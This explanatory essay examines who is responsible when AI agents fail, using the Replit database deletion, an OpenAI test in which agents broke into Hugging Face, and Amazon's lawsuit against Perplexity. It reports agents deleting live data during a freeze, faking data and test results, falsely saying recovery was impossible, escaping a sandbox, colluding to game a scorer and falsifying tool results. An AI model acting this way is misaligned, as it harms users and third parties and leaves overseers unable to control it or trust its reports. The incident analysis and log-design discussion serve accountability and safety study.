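The false reports began before the deletion. Lemkin complained that the agent had spent a day hiding bugs behind fake data and fake reports, and had misreported a unit test (an automatic check on one piece of code). TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates this to 17 July, while The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) dates it to 18 July. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent wrongly claimed in one report that almost all of the system was working.

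By then Lemkin had declared a freeze. The agent had a file of standing instructions to make no more changes without explicit permission and to show Lemkin every proposed change first.

On 18 July he found the database empty. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* reports that the agent first said the system had worked when he last logged in and that "something happened between then and now that cleared the data". The agent did not mention any action of its own.

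Lemkin then asked a question that began, "So you deleted our entire database without permission", and mentioned the freeze. The agent confirmed that it had. It listed its violations and said it had deleted data on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. When Lemkin asked it to rate the severity of its actions, it answered 95 out of 100.

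The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback (returning the project to an earlier saved state) was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, and that there were no automatic backups. On 19 July he posted that the rollback had worked.

Lemkin recovered the data, and he had complained about fake data before he reported the deletion. Some accounts still get this wrong, including the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident entry partly written by AI. It refers to "permanent data loss" and states that the agent fabricated data to cover up the deletion.

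### What Replit admitted and changed

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted data from the production database. He called this unacceptable and said it "should never be possible". The agent could do it because Replit used one database for previewing, testing and running an app, so an agent trying out a change was working on live data. SaaStr says it never imagined that the preview and live versions shared a database.

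Replit began to give each app separate development and production databases and to limit the agent to the development one by default. Masad said Replit already had backups and could restore a whole project with one click. He also said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", and Replit gave it that access. NDTV reported that he promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem to determine exactly what had happened.

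The freeze was an instruction to the model, like the safety rules PocketOS wrote for Cursor, and no software enforced it. When Lemkin tried to impose another freeze on 20 July, the agent broke it within seconds. Masad said Replit was working on a planning mode in which users could discuss changes with the agent without risking their code. SaaStr welcomed the idea but doubted that it would be a real freeze.

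Separate databases would probably have prevented the deletion, but they would not have addressed the agent's false statement that the data was gone for good. Access to the documentation should make such statements rarer, though a model can still misreport documentation it has read.

### How a false report does harm

Users rely on an agent's report to decide what to do next, so a false report can itself cause harm. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged the agent's account instead of relying on it if he had known what he later learned. SaaStr writes that the false claim "nearly prevented data recovery".

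Because of the false claim, Lemkin believed for about a day that his data was gone. The harm could easily have been greater. A rollback on Replit discards everything done since the saved state, so the longer a user believes a report like this one, the more work a rollback is likely to discard. If Lemkin had spent the weekend re-entering 400 of his executives by hand and then discovered that he could roll back, he would have had to give up that work or merge the two sets of records himself.

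The Stack suggests that Lemkin should have read the manual, since Replit's quick-start guide already described rollbacks and stated that they covered database changes. This criticism is fair, because trying a rollback would have taken him very little effort. But the guide also described a rollback as affecting the "development environment", which would leave many readers unsure whether it also covered a live database. Replit also promoted its service with the story of a manager who had "0 coding skills", and such a customer is likely to ask the agent about the platform.

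Replit seems more to blame for the second harm than Lemkin. It deployed an agent that users would ask for help in an emergency, but hadn't given the agent the documentation on recovery. The harm easily meets Porter and colleagues' test of foreseeability. Anthropic shares some of the blame, since its model could have answered that it didn't know whether the data was recoverable.

Replit could also answer this question without relying on the model. Ordinary software can read the list of saved states and display the latest one next to a restore button, regardless of what the agent has written. This works only if the display is accurate. Railway's display wrongly made PocketOS's backups look unavailable.

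### Why a confession is weak evidence

News reports gave a lot of space to the agent's statement that it had "panicked", which reads like a witness's account of a state of mind. The model produced this statement in the same way as its false one about rollbacks, by generating text that plausibly continued the conversation. A long admission of guilt was a likely continuation because Lemkin's question already contained the accusation. Goedecke also points out, in *Do not yell at the language model*, that Lemkin had been very hard on the agent, even asking it for a grovelling apology letter to Replit's support staff.

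A model can still report accurately on what it did if the text it is given includes its earlier tool calls, but it has no comparable record of why it chose them. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model generates an explanation through the same process as any other output, without information about how it arrived at the original decision. The paper concludes that genuine introspection is unlikely but does not rule it out.

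*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) supports this view with an experiment on six leading models. The models judged the ages of people who had written various answers, learned the truth and then explained their judgements. One model was especially self-critical. A word such as "stereotype" appeared in 68 of its 114 explanations, and 108 of them began by thanking the user. This model described the bias most fluently, yet its judgements were the most affected by it. The task involved no tools, so it is only indirect evidence about agents, but it shows that a model can convincingly diagnose its own error without having it under control.

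Lemkin's agent got at least one detail of its confession wrong, or badly exaggerated it. It wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", but SaaStr describes nine days of building.

The agent's explanation of the deletion is also hard to follow. According to the screenshots, it ran a command called db:push because the database already appeared empty. It thought the command was safe because Drizzle, a library that manages database structure, had reported "No changes detected". If the database was already empty, something else had emptied it, possibly an earlier command from the same agent. If Drizzle had found nothing to change, it is unclear why db:push would have deleted anything. Masad's statement establishes that the agent deleted the data but not which command did it, and Lemkin never posted his full prompts or the complete sequence of events. The PocketOS agent's confession should be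 read with the same caution.

A false self-diagnosis can do further damage if the agent stores it. In the Reflexion method, an agent that fails at a task writes a critique of its attempt and reads it before trying again. These critiques can improve results. *Honest Lying* (2026) cites a score of 91% on a set of programming problems, against 80% for GPT-4 without the critiques. But an agent that wrongly concludes an approach always fails will never test it again. If Lemkin's agent had saved a note that Replit could not restore databases, it might have repeated the claim after the next accident without checking.

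### Tracing a failure to one step

If the agent can't be relied on to explain a failure, someone else has to find the cause in the logs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called Who&When to test how well language models do this. It contains failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. For each failure, people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed.

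They tried three ways of using a model as the investigator. It could read the whole log at once, go through it step by step until it found the error, or repeatedly halve the log and choose the half that contained the error. The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2%. Reading the whole log worked better for finding the agent, and going step by step worked better for finding the step. Some gap is expected because a log has far more steps than agents. The models dated from early 2025, and current ones would probably do considerably better.

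Even a good reader of logs can blame the wrong step, because the place where an error becomes visible is often not where it began. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Of Errors and Echoes*, address this with a training method called ECHO. An agent in training usually learns from a score for the finished task, which doesn't tell it which of its decisions were bad. ECHO has a separate model, the judge, sort decisions into four types:

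- A **new error** breaks a requirement when the information needed to avoid the error was in view.
- An **inherited consequence** carries an earlier error forward before anything has revealed it.
- A **missed correction** leaves an error in place after it has become visible and the agent could have fixed it.
- A **successful correction** puts an error right, and the tool's results confirm it.

The judge first reads the whole attempt and proposes where errors began and how they spread. It then assesses up to eight steps, including at least two it hadn't proposed, in case it missed something. It assesses each step in a separate request that contains only what the agent could see before taking that step, so that it doesn't blame the agent for failing to use information that arrived later.

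In Diao and colleagues' example, a customer asks for item A and insists on paying by gift card.

| Step | What the agent does | Type | Share of the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects item B, which has the identifier K72 | New error | 1/8 |
| 2 | Checks whether K72 is in stock, before anything shows that it is the wrong item | Inherited consequence | 0 |
| 3 | Keeps using K72 after a result has revealed the mismatch | Missed correction | 1/8 |
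| 4 | Goes back to item A | Successful correction | Limited credit |
| 5 | Pays by credit card | New error | 1/2 |

The shares in the table follow from the paper's rules. The two requirements carry equal weight, 1/2 each. The agent put the wrong item right, so that consequence has a severity of 1/2 and counts for 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which steps 1 and 3 split equally. The wrong payment stands at the end, so it has a severity of 1 and counts for 1/2, all of it at step 5. (The full penalty adds a charge for a faulty decision in itself.)

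Step 2 also used the wrong item, but the agent could not yet have noticed, so ECHO adds no penalty for it. The credit for step 4 is at most half the penalty for step 1. Without such a limit, an agent could learn to make mistakes to collect the reward for fixing them.

Diao and colleagues trained two small open models with ECHO on 92 simulated customer-service tasks. Each ranked first among the compared models of its size on five of six tool-use benchmarks. The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, improved as follows.

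| Benchmark | Before training | With ECHO | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 26.4% | 40.6% | 40.2% |
| BFCL-v3 (function calls over several turns) | 28.9% | 49.2% | 43.7% |
| ToolSandbox (tasks with intermediate goals) | 59.7% | 74.4% | 68.9% |

ECHO's lead on τ²-Bench is tiny, but its rivals were trained differently, so comparing training variants is more informative. ECHO scored 9.5 points higher there than training on final results alone and 2.8 points higher than a version that only penalised the first error in each attempt. When Diao and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, removing the separate assessment of what the agent could see caused the largest drop.

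These scores measure how often the trained agents complete tasks. They suggest that the judge's labels are useful for training, but an agent can learn from labels that are only right most of the time. An investigator would need to know how often the labels are right, which these scores don't measure.

The four types still help in analyzing the Replit case. Running a database command during the freeze was a new error if the instruction was in view, whether or not that command emptied the database. Without the documentation, the agent could not have known that a rollback would work, and blaming it for not knowing would be hindsight. But it made a separate error, which didn't follow from the deletion, when it stated as fact that recovery was impossible. As far as anyone has shown, it had no good evidence that a rollback would fail.

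### What a record alone cannot settle

Diao and colleagues also prove that even a perfect reader of a log may be unable to determine the cause of a failure. Suppose an attempt contains two errors and fails. Correcting the first error would have prevented the failure if both errors were needed to cause it, but not if either was enough on its own. The log is identical in the two cases, yet by Chockler and Halpern's measure each error has a degree of responsibility of 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. ECHO needs some rule for dividing the consequences, so it splits them equally, which Diao and colleagues describe as a convention.

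To find out which case applies, someone has to rerun the task from just before the first error, with that error corrected. This takes several runs because a model may act differently each time, and it requires saved states of both the conversation and the database. Replit's saved states include both, according to its *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*.

According to the guide that The Stack quotes, a rollback also reverts the conversation with the agent. Unless Replit kept another copy, a user who restores lost data this way may also erase part of the evidence of how the agent lost it.

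### What a usable log must hold

SaaStr wants logs that would let a company's compliance staff understand exactly what an AI system did and why. A good log can hold everything needed to check an explanation or repeat the run, though no log can record the "why" directly. Such a log needs six entries for each action.

| Entry | What it would settle about the Replit deletion |
|---|---|
| The instruction | Whether the freeze was in force, and in what words |
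| The context the model saw | Whether the freeze, or anything about rollbacks, was in front of the model at that moment |
| The call | Which command emptied the database, and when |
| The credential | Which identity had permission to change live data, and who had granted it |
| The result | What the database returned, including how many records it held before and after |
| The report | What the agent told Lemkin, and whether any result supported it |

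The context is the entry that deployers are most likely to leave out, because it looks like a duplicate of the conversation. The two differ once software shortens a long conversation, as happened when Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction to wait. An investigator with only the full conversation would conclude that the model had ignored the instruction. Diao and colleagues therefore have their judge work from what remained after any shortening, plus anything the software had retrieved from memory.

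Saving the whole context at every call would waste storage. If an agent makes 50 calls and each adds 1,000 words to the conversation, the 50 copies total 1,275,000 words. The software can instead save one copy of the full conversation, which is 50,000 words, and note what it removed or inserted before each call. Much of this text will be private, since it includes every email or customer record the agent read, so the deployer has to limit who can see the log and how long to keep it.

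The software around the agent should write the log and store it where neither the agent nor a rollback can change it. The agent's own summary belongs in the log only as the last entry, the report, which someone can then compare with the earlier entries. That comparison can be simple, as one of Diao and colleagues' test cases shows. After a message failed to send, the untrained model switched on the phone's cellular service and, without resending the message, told the user that it had been delivered. The log contains no second call to the messaging tool.

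## When developer, deployer and user are one company: OpenAI and Hugging Face

Amazon held most of the roles in the Kiro outage, but the damage was small and mostly limited to one of its own services. In July 2026, OpenAI held nearly all the roles when its agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had trained the models, started the agents, supplied their tools and chosen their task, a cybersecurity test.

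A few outsiders played small parts. The test's creators supplied its tasks, another company made some of the software in the test environment, and some Hugging Face users had left credentials where anyone online could find them. None of them had a say in whether the test ran. OpenAI therefore has hardly anyone else to blame, but the company and the state of California still disagree about what it has to answer for.

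### The attack

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI wanted to know the models' full ability, so it ran them with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet.

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal research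 model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release.

Many of these agents had a task they could not solve. OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that no model has ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The test's creators had already said that some tasks might be impossible.

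According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents wanted to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI and Hugging Face put more weight on a search for the answers themselves. Wijk and colleagues' account has better support, because they read the reasoning that the models wrote as they worked, and many agents were already sure that their task had no answer. Such reasoning is still text from a model, but it is better evidence than the confession Lemkin got from his agent afterwards. In both accounts, the agents treated a passing score as the whole goal, much as Dana's agent treated an empty afternoon as the whole goal.

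OpenAI says that between 11 and 13 July, agents got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other models, datasets or applications that its customers use, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

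### When people noticed

OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that it did not have to stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI shut that service down and added restrictions |
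| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 17 July | The day after Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A new alert revealed suspicious activity inside OpenAI's systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected this activity to the break-in, told Hugging Face and blocked the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasizes that OpenAI went a week without knowing what its agents had done. California's lawyers say OpenAI claims to have learned of the break-in from Hugging Face, but OpenAI says in its report that it found out from its own alert on 19 July. In both accounts, Hugging Face noticed the break-in first.

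The decisions of 27 June and 7 July probably matter more for judging responsibility than the delay in July, because people made them with some knowledge of what the agents were doing. OpenAI took the second warning seriously enough to revoke the agents' credentials, close the weaknesses it had found and report a flaw to the software's maker. But agents were on the internet again on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed. OpenAI's explanation is that the leaders in charge of incident response had not yet understood that the agents were communicating, or why that mattered.

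### Records that belong to one company

Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified tool results in about 7% of them, always on a small scale. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, so the two reports may be about different records.

Even so, an investigator can no longer assume that a transcript is accurate just because software outside the agent wrote it. The investigator needs to check the result of a tool call against a second record, kept by whoever received the call. Hugging Face's own record proved useful. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

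No outsider has a matching record of what the agents did inside OpenAI. Tracing a failure from logs is hard even when the logs are complete, and in this case nearly all of them belong to the company under suspicion.

OpenAI gave the outside investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and did not pay them. It also set the scope of their work, which mostly covered 7 to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. They state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) lists what they had agreed not to examine, including how well the safeguards worked and how far the security breach extended. The independent evidence is therefore about the agents, and the public has only OpenAI's account of the decisions of 27 June and 7 July.

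A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the investigation blamed OpenAI for these terms and wanted a neutral body to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates an American air crash, by law if companies won't agree to it. An airline can't limit a crash investigation to the aircraft and exclude its maintenance department. The commenter's proposal seems right for serious incidents.

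### California's suit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company it controls. It also lists 100 "Does", placeholders that let the state add defendants later.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests but provided neither, and so broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also alleges a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. On this theory, everyone who relies on internet-connected computers is at risk and should not have to pay for protection against OpenAI's experiments.

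Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", though the state expects OpenAI to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. He says OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, in an environment it should have known was flawed, without proper oversight. He also writes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and either ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI's own timeline supports his claim about the signs. It will be harder to prove his explanation that OpenAI's culture puts growth ahead of safety.

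He also says the attack was one of many. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, leaving more than 50 undisclosed. These may not all have been serious, but Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding the details needed to judge, and of answering his subpoenas with blog posts and redacted letters.

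In the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked or gained unauthorised access to foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information, and that they took administrator-level control of OpenAI's own critical systems.

The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from those practices and repay money that people lost because of them. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), each defendant could also owe a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each and held both companies liable, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total would be far larger if the court instead counted each misled customer as a violation. The orders are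 probably the greater threat, since they could change how OpenAI tests every future model.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes a reply from OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who wrote that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also pointed to OpenAI's work since July, including its technical report, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions.

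The case has barely begun, and no court has ruled on any of the allegations. Most recently, Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Separately, 15 states have jointly demanded more transparency from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" the model, but the model behind most of the attack never left the company's research programme.

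### Why the law did not require a report

California already had a law on the most capable AI models, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. According to the text published by CounselStack, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

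A committee analysis from the California State Assembly lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- **Stolen or altered weights.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training sets), changes them or copies them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- **Catastrophe.** A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
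- **Deception.** A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody died or was injured. The harm was also far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident.

That leaves deception. The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to deception, and only when the evaluation is designed to elicit it. ExploitGym measures skill at hacking, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion too broadly when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

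OpenAI has a better argument. Both its report and the independent one conclude that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and seldom showed signs of trying to deceive people. The law also requires that the deception demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. A prosecutor could dispute both points, because the scorer belonged to OpenAI and an attack on a company by 700 agents could indicate such a risk. But on the most natural reading of the law, OpenAI had no duty to report.

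A duty to report would have made little difference to this incident, because OpenAI went public a day after it made the connection. It would matter more for incidents the public hasn't heard about. When one company is the developer, deployer and user, and the victim doesn't notice, nobody outside the company knows there is anything to report. SB 53 covers some internal use of models. According to a copy of the bill published by the law firm Sidley, large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use, but these summaries of expected risks don't replace reports of actual incidents.

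### The argument for a responsibility gap

OpenAI's report attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". If that is accurate, the incident might be an example of the responsibility gap that Andreas Matthias described in 2004. He assumes that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and know enough to foresee its behaviour. The maker of an ordinary machine fixes the rules it follows, so a failure usually traces back to the maker's design or to an operator who ignored the manual. A learning machine changes its own rules through experience, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do, and it would be unjust to hold them responsible for it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

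The Hugging Face attack fits this argument unusually well. Nobody at OpenAI instructed an agent to attack another company. OpenAI discovered only in a review after the attack that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had increased over parts of the training, because both sometimes earned a reward. No single agent's behaviour would have revealed the plan either, because hundreds of agents divided the work, and some sacrificed their own tasks to get information for the others. Wijk and colleagues think that even a long-lived agent of similar ability could not have achieved as much alone. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "an absolutely wild incident", and an engineer has a decent excuse for failing to predict something that astonished a specialist.

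A defender of Matthias can also point out that no human being intended the break-in. When KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, to imagine that a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion, he said people would call it cyber-espionage and it would probably be a crime. The agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and nearly all of those active at its height joined anyway, though at least one refused. A person who joined under those circumstances would deserve severe blame. If Porter and colleagues are right that an AI system cannot deserve blame, nobody is left to bear it.

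### Foreseeing the kind of act

Critics reply that Matthias requires too much foresight. People who cannot foresee a particular act can often foresee that kind of act, and they are responsible for taking precautions against it.

Negligence law has long worked in roughly this way. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a Scottish case that the House of Lords decided in 1963, Post Office workers left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in while two boys were playing there and caused an explosion that badly burned one of them. The workers could not have foreseen the explosion, but they could have foreseen that a child might get burned, and the court held that this was enough for liability.

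OpenAI knew that its models could be dangerous. It ran ExploitGym to find out how well they could hack, and it had deliberately removed the filters that would have stopped them. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that their work there had covered what happens when models can cheat their way through the infrastructure they run on. Three months before the attack, Mythos, a model Anthropic was still developing, had escaped from a closed test system at a researcher's request and then gone further than the researcher had asked. Pusateri's remark that every major lab has identified the challenge is a fair answer to the charge that OpenAI was unusually careless. But it may also help California, because it implies that this kind of behaviour was foreseeable, unless the labs identified the problem only after July.

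The same reply applies to control. OpenAI could not direct each agent's next step, but it could decide whether the test ran, and it stopped the test once it understood what was happening. It also had better precautions available. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products could make the models over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. These results are preliminary and benefit from hindsight, and a test of maximum ability has to leave some safeguards off. But OpenAI also has a system in which a second model reviews risky actions. Using it to catch agents that left the test environment would not necessarily have lowered their scores for legitimate hacking.

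The weakness of this reply is that "kind of act" can mean almost anything. If it is enough to foresee that an AI system might do something bad, every developer is to blame for every accident. A sensible limit is to require a description specific enough for people to know which precaution to take. In early May, knowing that "models sometimes cheat on tests" would not have led anyone at OpenAI to expect an attack on another company. By 27 June, responders knew that agents in this test were communicating and probing the network, which was a specific reason to stop it. By 7 July, they also knew that agents had taken over an internal service. Porter and colleagues' condition of foreseeability seems to have been met by late June at the latest. It is more debatable whether two days of repairs met the expected standard of care, and there was hardly any industry standard for restarting a test after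 agents had escaped from it.

The lack of intent is a harder objection to answer. On this account, OpenAI is to blame for carelessness, which is a lesser wrong than a deliberate break-in, so some of the blame that a human burglar would deserve falls on no one. That need not be alarming, because someone can still be responsible for a harm that no one intended. If a zookeeper leaves a cage open and a tiger kills a visitor, people blame the zookeeper for leaving the cage open, but not for murder. The comparison is imperfect because the model, unlike a tiger, wrote beforehand that the attack was unethical.

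A different gap may exist inside OpenAI. One team saw forbidden activity in May, on-call staff let a test continue in June, and the leaders who dealt with the outage in July did not understand the agents' communication. Perhaps no individual knew enough to deserve much blame for what followed. Giving one company every role did not remove this problem of many hands, but it did make the company easier to hold responsible, because OpenAI as a whole had the information and could have made sure it reached the people deciding whether to continue. Bonta's claim about misleading promises is simpler still, since people at OpenAI chose what to tell the public, whatever the agents did later.

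An article from SIGAI, the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on artificial intelligence, warns that talk of "autonomy" can distract from human decisions. OpenAI's report calls the attack the first known case of an "automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". That description may well be accurate, but it leaves out the people who switched off the safeguards, let the June test continue and restarted testing on 7 July. Bonta makes a similar complaint about stories of "rogue" AI, and under California's AB 316 a defendant can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. OpenAI can still argue that its precautions were reasonable, and the court will need evidence about its staff's decisions, which the outside investigators had agreed not to examine.

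## Whose access an agent uses: Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's shopping assistant generally does what its users want, unlike the agents at Amazon, Replit and OpenAI, which did damage that nobody had asked for. The dispute is about who can give the assistant permission. It is part of Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, and can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. Users allowed this, but Amazon had forbidden it, and in November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under a law against hacking.

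The appeal court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), describes how the assistant works. Comet runs on the user's computer, as Google Chrome does. When a user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Interpretation and tool selection therefore happen largely on Perplexity's servers, while execution happens on the user's computer, and the appeal depended on this division.

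Amazon is in the position of an unwilling tool provider. It wanted Comet to show when an agent was active by sending a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the software making a request. That would have let Amazon block the assistant, and Perplexity chose not to identify the agent this way. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered Comet's string after Amazon first identified and blocked the assistant.

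### The complaint and the injunction

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's store, and it repeated this after the launch. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet was evading identification, appeared to put customers' data at risk and made shopping worse, for instance by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery.

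Amazon sued four days later. It wrote that "Perplexity's trespass involves code rather than a lockpick" and that this made it no less unlawful, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying. It also said that Comet stores a user's Amazon credentials only on the user's device, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025).

The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law that dates from 1984, and on California's counterpart to it. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, but a victim can also sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity

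1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. had no authorisation, or went beyond what it had,
3. obtained information by doing so,
4. took that information from a "protected" computer, which includes any computer used in interstate commerce, and
5. caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

A large company can easily meet the last requirement. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, for example, 50 hours would be enough. Amazon counted the many hours its staff had spent on tools to detect and block Comet.

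The closest precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for California and other western states, decided in 2016. Power ran a site that showed a user's contacts from several social networks on one page. In a promotional campaign, it rewarded users for inviting friends and caused messages to go out to those friends inside Facebook. Power carried on after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter, and the court held Power liable. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the rule as allowing a platform to revoke a third party's access even where users have voluntarily shared their credentials.

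On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney followed that precedent and issued a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept the assistant off Amazon while the case continued. She had earlier indicated that it was a close call. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon".

McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, recalls calling the judge's decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents. But *Power Ventures* bound the judge, and on its face it covered a company that kept using customers' accounts after the platform had told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit suspended the ban on 17 March, the day it was due to start, so it never took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

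### Who entered Amazon's computers

Three judges heard the appeal in June. According to a report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. On 4 August the panel lifted the injunction. It held that Amazon was unlikely to prove the first element, access, so it did not rule on whether Perplexity had authorisation.

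Smith, who wrote the opinion, first traced the route the data takes, adopting the account in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), written for a digital-rights group and several allies. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon, Amazon sends the page to that computer, and the assistant then analyses what the browser has displayed. On this account, "Perplexity's servers never directly access Amazon's servers."

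Smith ruled out the assistant itself as the one that had accessed Amazon. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and he read "whoever" to mean a person or an organisation. However advanced the assistant is, he wrote, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". That left the user and Perplexity.

Smith concluded that Perplexity did not access Amazon through the tool, writing, "It is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers". He took his definition of access from *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision that describes it as "the act of entering a computer system itself" or a part of one, such as a folder. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but in his view those activities "by themselves" did not amount to entry.

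This is the weakest step in the argument. Suppose a criminal takes over a stranger's home computer and uses it to break into a bank. The bank receives requests only from the home computer, but nobody would say that the stranger had accessed the bank and the criminal had not. Comet's users, unlike the stranger, asked for the shopping and knew that software was doing it. So the users' consent must matter as well as the route of the requests, although the opinion relies mainly on the route.

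Neither of the main precedents settled the question. Smith wrote that the case differed from *Power Ventures* "in several respects", but he gave only one, that the earlier court had assumed access without discussing it. He admitted that the earlier court's description implied Power had accessed Facebook's servers. Perplexity relied on *Meta v. BrandTotal*, in which a trial court found no access where a browser extension passively recorded data Facebook had already sent to its users. Smith noted that Comet's assistant appears to do more than that.

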